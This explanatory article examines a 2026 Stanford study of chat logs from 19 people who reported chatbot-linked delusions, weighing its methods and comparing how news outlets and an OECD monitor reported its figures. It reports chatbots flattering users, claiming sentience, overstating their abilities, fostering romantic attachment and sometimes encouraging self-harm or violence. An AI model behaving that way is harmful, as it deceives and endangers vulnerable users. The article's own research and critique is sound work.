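# How the Press and Policymakers Received Stanford's 2026 Study of Chatbot Delusions and Suicidal Thoughts

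## What did the Stanford study examine, and what did it find?

In March 2026, a team led from Stanford University posted *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) as a preprint, a research paper made public, often before peer review is complete. The team analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that an AI chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The paper later appeared at the 2026 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a computer science conference.

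During 2025, reporters had already described users who came to believe they had discovered new physics or that their chatbot was alive, and some of those cases ended in hospitalisation or death. Outside researchers, however, mostly lacked the conversations themselves. Moore and colleagues cite two earlier clinical works, a case study of one patient and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful, but neither analysed transcripts. The Stanford team had chat logs that often ran to thousands of messages. Some came from people the press had already covered, and one came from a person who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

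### The terms

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. Nobody can tell from a single chat message whether a belief is fixed, so Moore and colleagues used a different test. They classified a message as showing delusional thinking if it expressed apparently sincere belief in something physically impossible, logically impossible or extremely implausible by the standards of shared reality. They excluded jokes, fiction, metaphor and widely held beliefs such as astrology or the common religions.

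A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's delusional beliefs grow as the chatbot affirms and extends them. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes how a spiral usually develops. A user puts forward a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the chatbot encourages it or helps to build on it. The exchange then escalates because the chatbot keeps giving attention and reassurance without the pushback that a friend or therapist would give. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or elevate the user.

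The popular label for the phenomenon is "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because a delusion is a symptom, whereas psychosis is a wider clinical picture that also includes hallucinations, disorganised thought and impaired functioning.

### Nineteen logs

The team ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026, asking volunteers to describe their experience and upload their chat logs. It advertised on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants. The Human Line Project, a Quebec-based support group for people harmed by chatbots, provided more logs with the individuals' consent, after removing identifying details. Every survey question was optional and the Human Line logs came without demographics, so the age and gender of most participants are unknown.

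The team excluded logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse (such as images) and logs without apparent evidence of delusions, which left nineteen usable logs. Every participant's log shows delusional thinking because the team required it for inclusion, so its presence is not a finding about people who complain about chatbots.

The 19 logs contain 4,761 conversations, although Stanford HAI loosely described them as "19 real conversations." The median conversation is 14 messages long, and the longest is 5,067. The logs vary widely in size. One participant supplied 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the two largest logs together make up almost half of all messages. Five participants supplied a single conversation each, the shortest of them 125 messages long.

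To keep the heaviest users from dominating the results, Moore and colleagues calculated most of their rates for each participant and then averaged across the 19. For example, the label for a chatbot expressing romantic interest applies to 45,086 messages, roughly a fifth of everything the chatbots wrote, but the average across participants is only 9.1% because these messages made up a much larger share of the longest logs.

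### From messages to codes

In this kind of research, a code is a label with a written definition that researchers attach to pieces of text. Five team members first read samples of every log and three logs in full, noting recurring themes. They also drew on psychiatric questionnaires and the diagnostic manual's criteria for psychotic disorders. With guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, they drafted 53 codes, tested them on real messages, and discussed their disagreements. After three rounds, they had 28 codes. Eight concern delusional content, eight concern harm to oneself or others, five concern sycophancy, and five concern the relationship between user and chatbot. The other two record whether a user mentions isolation or a mental health diagnosis. Some codes apply only to user messages and some only to chatbot messages.

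The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so the team used another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the 28 codes. For each code, the model received the definition, some worked examples, the message and the three messages before it. It returned a short rationale, the exact words that supported its judgment, and a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakably present). For most codes, the team counted a score of at least seven as a yes. For the codes about harm and a few others, it required at least nine because it preferred missing cases to raising false alarms.

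The team then checked the model's labels against human judgment. For each code, they drew ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random, 560 in all. Seven authors served as raters, with three rating each message without seeing the model's labels. The team measured agreement with kappa, the standard measure for this, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was .613 among the human raters. Between the model and the human majority it was .566, which is moderate and not far below the human figure.

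Almost all of the model's mistakes were false positives. It flagged 116 messages in which the human majority did not see the relevant code, and missed only 8 in which they did. On the 280 randomly drawn messages, which are the better guide to overall rates, the model found the relevant code 49 times and the human majority 25 times. These counts are too small to show much about any one of the 28 codes, but they suggest that the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

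The codes for suicidal and violent thoughts got an extra review because of their subject matter. Two authors read every message the model had flagged with either code and settled their disagreements by discussion. They kept 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so nearly four in ten of the violence flags were false alarms, even at the stricter cutoff. The paper's analyses use only the reduced counts. The review could not recover any messages the model had missed, such as a euphemistic hint at suicide.

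### What the logs contained

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved claims that the AI was sentient, with some overlap. One user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another became convinced, after a faulty physics explanation from the chatbot, that they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third started out writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. Six participants developed rituals, such as coded greetings to check that "their" chatbot was still there between sessions.

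For several codes, the table gives the average share of messages and shows how many of the Gemini model's flags in the validation sample the human majority confirmed.

| Code | Average share | Flags confirmed by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
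| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.1% of chatbot messages | 3 of 10 |

In the study's headline result, chatbots showed at least one form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages (the paper's introduction gives more than 80%). Most of that total comes from praise and encouragement, which the model used to label the messages identified fairly well, so the figure looks reasonably solid as a count. But it covers more than the word "sycophancy" suggests, including "You're on the right track" and paraphrases of the user's last message, which therapists use on purpose. The attribution of grand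 or cosmic importance is more troubling, but the evidence for it is weaker. Human raters confirmed fewer than a third of the model's flags and barely agreed with each other (kappa .167). The quoted examples leave no doubt that this behaviour occurred, but the reported rate of 37.5% of messages is less certain.

Users showed delusional thinking, as defined above, in 15.5% of their messages. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, carried at least one code from the "delusional" group, but that group is much wider than delusional thinking alone. It includes mystical talk of awakening and emergence, users treating the chatbot as a person, and chatbots overstating what they can do.

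Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and in 18 of the 19 logs. The code for this behavior is among the most reliable in the set, but its definition is broad. It includes statements such as "I love you" or "I wanted this to happen," even if the chatbot doesn't say it is conscious.

Romantic messages and suggestions that the chatbot was sentient tended to occur together. Fifteen of the 19 participants sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in the chatbot. After such a message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual.

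Conversations also went on longer after romantic messages. To measure this, Moore and colleagues took each message and counted how many more followed it in the same conversation. For each code they then fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error

where β₁ captures how much longer or shorter the remainder is when the code is present, comparing messages at the same relative point. For romantic interest, from either side, the remainder was on average more than twice as long. Claims of sentience also went with longer remainders.

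The authors acknowledge that romantic topics could promote heavy use or result from it. Flirtation may keep people talking, but people already having a very long conversation may also be more likely to turn to romance. The statistical model also has no term for the individual participant, so a few people who were both romantic and prone to long conversations could account for much of the effect.

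### Suicidal and violent thoughts

The team examined the chatbot's replies to the 69 validated messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These categories overlap, since one reply can both acknowledge despair and urge the user to call a crisis line. The researchers treat acknowledgment as appropriate in itself, because talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients.

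The chatbots responded worse to messages about violence. After the 82 messages confirmed to be about harming others, the chatbot validated the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7% and encouraged it in 33.3%. A passage in the main text gives 17% for encouragement, but the figure and the project's web page both give 33.3%. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot proposed that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her at his side.

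These percentages are based on few messages and few participants. They come from a statistical model that adds two imaginary cases at the background rate to each real tally, which makes estimates from scarce data more stable. Reversing this adjustment gives about 7 of the 69 suicidal messages for the 9.9% figure and about 28 of the 82 violent ones for the 33.3% figure. Only three participants sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones.

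Another weakness is that the researchers checked by hand every message in which a user voiced suicidal or violent thoughts, but report no such check for the chatbot's replies, where they relied on the Gemini model. In the validation sample, the human majority confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for "facilitates violence" and 3 of 10 for "facilitates self-harm". The share of one third could therefore be a substantial overcount. The model may well do better on replies that come straight after a threat, where the context is plain, but nobody has published that comparison. Some chatbots clearly did encourage a user who was talking about killing people, since the researchers quote the replies.

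### What the design cannot show

None of these percentages describes chatbot users in general. The 15.5% figure, for example, is a share of user messages, not of users. The 19 people studied came forward because something had gone wrong, and SPIRALS, the Stanford-based research group behind the work, still recruits with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" That is a sensible way to find severe cases, but estimating how common they are would require a sample of ordinary users. Moore and colleagues write that such experiences may be rare.

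The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots praised users in 65% of messages in these logs, for example, we could not tell whether that was high without logs from people who talked to the same chatbots for as long and came to no harm. The researchers state that their codes can appear in healthy conversations and that the set of codes cannot be used to distinguish delusional logs from others.

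*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) comes nearest to a comparison, though it compares chatbots rather than people. It replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 participants' logs to other models and scored the new replies with 16 of the chatbot codes. Every model scored lower than the original transcripts on sycophancy, delusional content, relationship talk and facilitation of harm, but all still showed some of the behaviours. The delusional codes applied at a rate of 86.2% in the original replies and 15.6% in those of OpenAI's later GPT-5.4.

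OpenAI's GPT-4o was behind most of the original conversations whose model could be identified. Replayed on the same histories, it scored 50.3% on the delusional codes, compared with 86.2% for the original transcripts. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had chosen excerpts that contained harmful behaviour. They add that the replay left out things the original users' chatbots may have had, such as memory of earlier conversations. Some of the apparent progress of newer models therefore comes from how the excerpts were chosen and replayed. When the researchers placed 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, models failed to discourage self-harm after suicidal statements 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

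The hardest question is whether the chatbot caused the delusions. A user might have become delusional anyway and included the chatbot in the delusion, as earlier patients did with radio and television. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this question with the same 19 participants. Randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or do not encourage delusions would settle it but would be unethical. They therefore asked the weaker question of whether the chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict.

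A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots merely echoed their users. Users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest influence over time was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, so once it had begun to endorse a delusion, it tended to continue. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, but it isn't proof, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, because something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could push both the user and the chatbot in the same direction.

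The researchers had only the chat logs and what participants chose to report about themselves, without medical records or official diagnoses. Mehta and colleagues call the delusion label "a research annotation of message content, not a clinical diagnosis", and warn against using the method for clinical triage or population screening. A log also shows only what someone typed. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral, and heard about lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. The interviews cover harm that the message counts leave out, but these participants, too, had identified themselves as harmed.

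The codes behind these results vary widely in reliability. The overall kappa of .566 averages over labels that work very well, such as romantic interest from the chatbot (.898), and labels that hardly work, such as platonic affinity from the chatbot (.028). Moore and colleagues single out the code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, reporting agreement of only 0.08 between the model and the human majority; their appendix gives 0.250, which is still poor. With 20 test messages per code, even the good scores are rough. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool for broad statistics, or as a first filter before humans read the messages.

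## How did the study reach the news, and which outlets covered it?

The press was already covering delusions linked to chatbots when the Stanford paper came out. On 7 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his team had found patients whose delusions or mania seemed to worsen with heavy chatbot use. Their research appears to be the review of psychiatrists' notes that Moore and colleagues cite. On 15 March, Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* summarised a Guardian article about a review in The Lancet Psychiatry by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London. The review concluded that chatbots may encourage delusional thinking, especially in vulnerable people. The Stanford study added evidence from large numbers of actual conversations.

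Moore and colleagues posted their paper in March on arXiv, a public server for research papers, and on their project's website. The Financial Times was apparently the first to report it, in a story by Cristina Criddle that other journalists were citing by 18 March. The New York Post and India's Business Standard ran stories that day. Entrepreneur and the Canadian business site The Logic followed on 19 March, Futurism on 20 March and MIT Technology Review on 23 March. Stanford published its own article four weeks later, and CBS News in the United States and the ABC in Australia returned to the subject after that. This list is incomplete and includes only English-language outlets.

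### The Financial Times and its rewrites

Singh's story for Business Standard, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, was a rewrite. Singh credited the Financial Times for the findings and for OpenAI's response, and interviewed nobody. Singh began by saying that chatbots may unintentionally strengthen delusional beliefs by agreeing with users so often, then listed percentages, some of which don't match the paper's. Singh also mentioned a December 2025 letter to AI developers from attorneys general of 42 US states, which Moore and colleagues cite in their introduction.

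The account was second-hand but kept many of the study's details. Readers in Delhi could learn which university did the work, how many logs the researchers had, which model was behind most of the conversations, and that the researchers had to ask users for the logs because AI companies rarely share such data.

DevX's undated article, *AI Chatbots Are Agreeing With Users Who Express Suicidal Thoughts*, also credits the Financial Times but includes much less detail about the study. It doesn't mention Stanford or the 19 participants. According to DevX, researchers at several institutions "tested how leading AI chatbots respond" to people in crisis, and users told the chatbots that they were being followed or could hear voices. Moore and colleagues instead read past conversations, some of them months long, between chatbots and people who believed what they were typing. DevX may have merged the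 Stanford paper with another study from the same month, in which researchers sent made-up psychotic messages to ChatGPT.

DevX also made a calculation that the Stanford data cannot support. Its article says 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and reasons that even a small percentage of harmful interactions would put millions of people at risk. The audience figure may be right, but the study recruited only people who reported harm, so it cannot show what percentage of interactions are harmful.

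### Reporters who went to the researchers

The Logic had a local reason to cover the paper, since the Human Line Project, a support group based in Quebec, supplied many of the logs. For *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*, Patriquin (2026) interviewed Jared Moore, the paper's first author, and Etienne Brisson, who founded the support group. The story opened by reporting that chatbots showed "signs of delusions in nearly half of their conversations" with people who had reported harm. Patriquin then connected the research to lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

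The headline's "often" is fair for how frequently the chatbots in these logs encouraged delusions, but it overstates how frequently they encouraged self-harm. The researchers found such encouragement in about one in ten of the replies to 69 suicidal messages. Patriquin is more careful in the text, and gives the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help.

In the interview, Moore also offered an explanation that the paper's statistics don't establish. He told Patriquin that conversations go on much longer after a chatbot claims feelings or consciousness, and said, "You begin to think the chatbots have sort of discovered the strategy". Moore and colleagues leave the direction of cause open in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that "relational themes promoted extremely long conversations." Patriquin attributed the idea to Moore and presented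 it as one possible reason, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

Harrison Dupré (2026) also interviewed Moore for Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. In 2025 Moore had published a study that used simulated users in crisis to test chatbots marketed as therapists, and the obvious next step was to look at what real users had experienced. Harrison Dupré opened with the finding that chatbots "frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs", which describes what the transcripts contain. Moore was more hesitant about whether the chatbots were responsible, saying that they "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," the spirals. Futurism put that quotation directly under the headline.

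Entrepreneur ran a summary of three short paragraphs, *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing* (Small, 2026). Small interviewed nobody, but the figures closely match the paper's. The wording is looser than the paper's; for example, Small called sycophancy "insincere flattery", though the researchers did not measure sincerity. Small also reported the main policy recommendation, that chatbots should not call themselves sentient or express romantic interest in users.

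MIT Technology Review was the last outlet to cover the study in March, and it focused on causation, the question the chat logs leave most open.

### Stanford's article and the stories after it

On 20 April, about a month after the first news stories, Stanford HAI published Andrew Myers's article on the research. Later in April, Stanford University republished it as *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* (2026), with a short summary at the top. The occasion for the coverage was now the FAccT conference, where the team was due to present the paper.

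Myers opened with chatbots becoming confidants, therapists and romantic partners, and gave much more space to why they behave this way than to percentages. Moore told Myers that the trouble was less "the evil AI" than a social miscalculation built into the models. They tend to defer to the user and keep the conversation going, which makes them better assistants. But they have no good way to slow down a conversation that is going wrong or to refer an unstable person to someone who can help. Nick Haber, a senior author, said that releasing helpful assistants for people to use in all sorts of ways was bound to have consequences, and that delusional spirals were an especially acute one. The article ended with proposals for developers and lawmakers.

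Myers noted that Stanford HAI had paid for part of the research. The article did not mention the industry support that Moore and colleagues acknowledge, which included a gift from OpenAI and free API access to OpenAI's and Google's models. The paper is unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that the money softened it, but readers of a university article about OpenAI's product might have wanted to know about the support.

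The April article seems to have shaped later coverage. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, a feature by Lauren Fichten last updated on 4 June, begins with Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles who went to the beach for a sunset date in April 2025 and found nobody there. In its description of the story, CBS attributed such delusions to chatbots that respond with approval to "grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas". A Stanford HAI writer had used almost the same words in April to paraphrase one study's account of how a spiral develops, but CBS used them to explain these delusions in general.

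Fichten's feature also started with a person, whereas the March stories usually started with a count of messages and brought in people as examples.

### What readers learned about the sample

All five reports in the table below said the study covered 19 people. They differed much more in how they described those people, especially in whether they mentioned that the researchers had picked them because they reported harm. Readers who weren't told this could easily think the percentages described ordinary chatbot use.

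| Report | Date (2026) | Researchers or others interviewed | Where readers learn how participants were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, Business Standard | 18 March | None | Near the end, in OpenAI's response |
| Small, Entrepreneur | 19 March | None | Third sentence |
| Patriquin, The Logic | 19 March | Moore, Brisson | First sentence |
| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | 20 March | Moore | First sentence, then in more detail |
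| Stanford HAI | 20 April | Moore, Haber | Nowhere |

Moore and colleagues state in their abstract that all the participants had reported harm or delusions. Singh's story mentions this only when OpenAI objects that the results do not reflect typical use. Its main account describes the participants simply as users who "agreed to participate in the study." Readers who got as far as OpenAI's response might reasonably have discounted this basic fact about the research because it appeared as part of a company's defence.

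Oddly, the university's own article described the sample worst. Stanford HAI wrote that the researchers had studied 19 conversations to understand how relationships with chatbots "too often" end badly, but omitted that every participant had been recruited after theirs had ended badly. The summary that Stanford University added repeated the figure of 19 conversations. Three short paragraphs in Entrepreneur described the sample more clearly than either.

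Several outlets also made the study sound bigger than it was. Harrison Dupré's headline called it "huge", Patriquin called it "major", and Small put the exact message count in the headline. The study is large for a collection of transcripts of this kind, but from more messages by the same person we would learn more about that person and very little about other users. Only 19 people had fallen into delusional spirals, but Entrepreneur's subheading reported "many people".

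Singh, Small and Patriquin did not mention peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They could have told readers that the paper was a preprint, but the standard warning that a study "has not been peer reviewed" might have been misleading, because other researchers had assessed at least one version of the paper. In their acknowledgements, Moore and colleagues thank three anonymous reviewers and a meta-reviewer (who weighs up the reviewers' reports) for improving the manuscript.

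The omission probably misled readers less than the missing information about recruitment did. Reviewers can require researchers to acknowledge that a sample is unrepresentative, as this team does, but review would not make the 19 volunteers representative. Reviewers also would not normally recheck the labels on hundreds of thousands of private messages, and the team has not released all of those messages.

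### How journalism helped to make the study

Moore and colleagues had advertised for volunteers through earlier news coverage. They cite, for example, a Bloomberg feature about people who had developed delusions while using ChatGPT. Readers who recognised their own experience in the article could then fill in the researchers' survey.

Journalists also referred some participants to the team after investigating the events described in their chat logs. Other participants had already shared their logs with the press and appeared in prominent stories. The abstract presents this as a strength, calling the study the first in-depth look at "such high-profile and veridically harmful cases", meaning cases where the harm really happened.

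A reporter who has interviewed the family and checked the documents can establish whether a user actually lost a job or contacted the authorities, which a chat log alone cannot show. Moore and colleagues write that the reporting confirmed the events in the logs of the people whom journalists had referred. The team also interviewed many of the same participants separately, and their accounts agreed with the logs, though the team relied on the participants' word in these interviews.

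The Human Line Project was the other main source of participants. Brisson told Patriquin that the group had referred 12 of the 19 cases. The group, founded in March 2025, had helped 357 people by then. Moore and colleagues do not give the number of referrals, but they thank Brisson, the group and Allan Brooks for connecting them with participants. The New York Times had reported in 2025 on Brooks, a Canadian, and his own weeks-long spiral with ChatGPT.

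A support group was a sensible place for researchers starting from scratch to look, but this choice affects what we can learn from the results. People who join a support group have usually come to see their beliefs as delusions, or have relatives who do. Anyone still convinced that their chatbot is alive would be less likely to join, and even less likely to give their logs to researchers studying harm.

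Cases that come through journalists are likely to be more dramatic than most, because a man who emails space agencies about a discovery makes a better story than one who quietly stops seeing his friends. The team also set aside eight logs that were not in English, so the study doesn't cover spirals in other languages.

"We aren't at all surprised by the results," Brisson told Patriquin, adding that this was the first study to show what the group had experienced on a large scale. Most of the participants came through his group, so the results were likely to look familiar to him. His comment is good evidence that the researchers described these cases recognisably, but it doesn't independently confirm that other cases look the same.

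The same people can also be counted more than once. Suppose a newspaper profiles a man in 2025, he gives his chat logs to Stanford, and the newspaper reports the Stanford results in 2026. A regular reader may think a scientific study has confirmed the earlier stories, when part of the study examines the same cases in more detail. Moore and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 had already appeared in the press, so nobody outside the team can tell how large the overlap is.

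Other research has also drawn on journalism. According to Slashdot's summary, Morrin's review in The Lancet Psychiatry examined existing media reports. In their interview study, Yang and colleagues attribute the term "AI-induced delusional spirals" to "recent media reports". Researchers often rely on journalism when a problem is new, because reporters can publish a single case within weeks, while researchers need ethics approval, participants and a method. Several of the early sources on the subject may therefore rest on overlapping cases.

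On 20 March, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, added an entry on the study to its monitor, which collects news about harm from AI. An AI system wrote the entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), and a notice on the page warns against treating it as the OECD's official view.

The entry classes the study as an "AI incident", on the grounds that the use of chatbots had "directly led to psychological harm". The justification refers to "the article", so the system apparently judged a news story rather than the paper. The researchers are more careful, writing that their work shows correlations and that others still need to establish cause. The entry also describes chatbots as "often" encouraging or facilitating self-harm, much like The Logic's headline. The database counts the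 Stanford study as one incident, although it covers 19 people, some of whom may already have entries from the original news reports.

### Other studies that readers could confuse with it

Myra Cheng and colleagues, also at Stanford, published research on sycophancy in the journal Science in March 2026, so news reports that month about "the Stanford study" of chatbots could have referred to that paper instead. Cheng also co-authored the delusions paper, which probably made the two easier to confuse.

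Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) reports that the team gave 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, existing requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers also tested in experiments how agreeable answers affected about 2,400 people.

That research deals with everyday situations such as a quarrel with a flatmate, and its participants had not reported delusions. The researchers controlled which answers people saw, so they could test the effect of agreement directly, at least over a short exchange. Moore and colleagues could not do that with old chat logs. But an experiment that brief cannot show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot all night for three weeks.

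Readers could also confuse the delusions study with a second paper, a test of ChatGPT in JAMA Psychiatry. This appears to be the work that Columbia Magazine describes, in which Columbia University researchers wrote messages in the voice of people with psychotic beliefs, sent them to ChatGPT, and examined whether it replied appropriately.

In one message, an imaginary person said a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity into a new era. ChatGPT called this a noble calling and suggested setting up a council of Earth ambassadors. The Columbia researchers could choose exactly what to send, which makes the replies easier to compare, but no real patients took part and the study couldn't follow how a person's beliefs grow over time. The researchers call for larger studies to find out whether chatbots fuel psychosis.

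A third piece of research caused at least one clear mix-up. Kartik Chandra and colleagues had posted *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, which Moore and colleagues cite as a simulation. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who always revises beliefs correctly given new evidence. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, the researchers came from institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and modelled a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that keeps agreeing. The paper is about what could happen in principle, so it needed no human subjects.

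Freiberger's *Stanford Just Proved That ChatGPT Makes You Trust False Beliefs* credited Stanford with proving that even rational people become delusional through repeated chats. This appears to be the MIT result misattributed to Stanford and combined with a figure from Cheng's sycophancy research. Freiberger writes in the list of main points that AI models affirm harmful actions 50% more than humans do, but the line under the headline changes this to chatbots making users "50% more confident in false beliefs". The first figure measures how often a chatbot agrees, while the second would measure how a person's beliefs change.

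The late-March coverage also included a much larger study that could have helped readers put the Stanford figures in proportion. According to Stephen (2026) in Irish Tech News, Sky News reported on 27 March that researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto had analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found "rare but concerning" cases of what they called reality distortion.

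## Why did outlets give different figures for the same findings?

Most of the disagreement started in the preprint, which gives conflicting figures for some findings, so two reporters could each copy it accurately and still contradict each other. In the results section, the researchers write that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases after a user expressed violent thoughts, but they give 33.3% in the caption to a chart of the same data. In the introduction, they report sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but in another caption they put it at more than 70%.

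Small, Patriquin and Harrison Dupré all used the 70% and 33% figures, which also appear in the summary that Moore and colleagues wrote for their project's website. Harrison Dupré quoted that summary on 20 March. The Register apparently used the paper's running text, because daily.dev's summary of its story, *Chatbots Romeos increase engagement, harm mental health*, gives over 80% and 17%. MIT Technology Review also reported 17%. The New York Post mixed the two sets. According to the blog Awesome Capital's repost of the Post story, *Chatbots fueling delusions, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachments in users* (2026), chatbots are sycophantic in more than 80% of responses and encourage violent thoughts in roughly a third of cases. Singh, retelling the Financial Times's account, gives figures from neither set.

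| Claim | Outlet | Figure | Matching passage in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged violence | Singh | About 10% | None; 9.9% is the rate for self-harm |
| | MIT Technology Review; The Register, via daily.dev | 17% | Results text |
| | Small, Harrison Dupré, Patriquin; New York Post, via Awesome Capital | About a third | Chart caption (33.3%) |
| Chatbot flattered or affirmed the user | Singh | Nearly two-thirds | Appendix, praise and encouragement only (65.0%) |
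| | Small, Harrison Dupré, Patriquin | Over 70% | Chart caption |
| | New York Post, via Awesome Capital; The Register, via daily.dev | Over 80% | Introduction |
| Signs of delusion | Singh; New York Post, via Awesome Capital | Over 15% of user messages | Abstract (15.5%) |
| | Small, Harrison Dupré | Nearly half of all messages | Chart caption (more than 45%) |
| | Patriquin | Nearly half of chatbots' conversations | None |
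| Users expressed romantic interest | Singh, Small | Nearly 80%; 15 people | Policy recommendations (15 of 19) |
| Chatbot claimed sentience | Harrison Dupré | In all 19 logs | Results text (all but one) |

### Three figures for violence

The 17% is probably a mistake. Moore and colleagues report in both their web summary and the paper's chart caption that chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The sentence with the 17% doesn't mention discouragement. It looks as though someone rounded 16.7% and attached it to the wrong behaviour, though the number could also be left over from an earlier analysis. If it was a mix-up, the outlets that reported 17% gave readers the rate of discouraging violence as the rate of encouraging it.

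In Business Standard, Singh reported that chatbots supported harmful actions in about 10% of responses to violent ideas, and encouraged self-harm in "a small number of cases." In the paper, 9.9% is the rate for self-harm, and the rate for violence is more than three times as high. Either the Financial Times or Singh, in rewriting its story, seems to have applied the self-harm rate to violence.

### How many cases the percentages describe

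All of these rates come from 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence, and the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of messages. For example, 9.9% of 69 is 6.8, and a third of 82 is 27.3. The reason is that the researchers add two imaginary cases at the background rate to each tally:

rate = (s + 2p) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of user messages of the relevant kind, s is how many of them the chatbot followed with the behaviour in question, and p is the background chance of that behaviour in any stretch of three messages. For replies about harm, p is around 1% or less, so the formula amounts to dividing by 71 instead of 69, or by 84 instead of 82. Working backwards from the published rates gives whole numbers each time, to within rounding.

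| User's message | Chatbot's behaviour | Published rate | Approximate count | Simple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 47 of 69 | 68.1% |
| | Discouraged it or pointed to help | 56.4% | 40 of 69 | 58.0% |
| | Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 7 of 69 | 10.1% |
| Violence | Validated the feelings | 59.6% | 50 of 82 | 61.0% |
| | Discouraged it | 16.7% | 14 of 82 | 17.1% |
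| | Encouraged or facilitated it | 33.3% | 28 of 82 | 34.1% |

These counts are reconstructions, because the researchers published only the rates. But they add a little evidence of the slip described above, since the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence rounds to 17% with or without the adjustment.

There are too few cases for the decimal places to mean much. One more bad reply would have moved the self-harm rate by about 1.4 percentage points. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20% for 7 of 69, and from about 25% to 45% for 28 of 82. Even those ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if each message were independent, and a few people sent many of the messages.

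A "case" also covers the three messages after a suicidal or violent one, rather than a single reply, and the researchers counted a behaviour if it occurred at least once in those three. In an ordinary back-and-forth, two of the three are chatbot replies, so a chatbot that gave a crisis line number in the first and encouraged self-harm in the second would count under both headings. If a user sent several suicidal messages in quick succession, one harmful reply could count for more than one of them, so the seven cases may involve fewer than seven replies. Singh wrote of 10% "of responses" and Patriquin of a third "of the messages". Both named the wrong unit, though few readers would have drawn a different conclusion from the right one.

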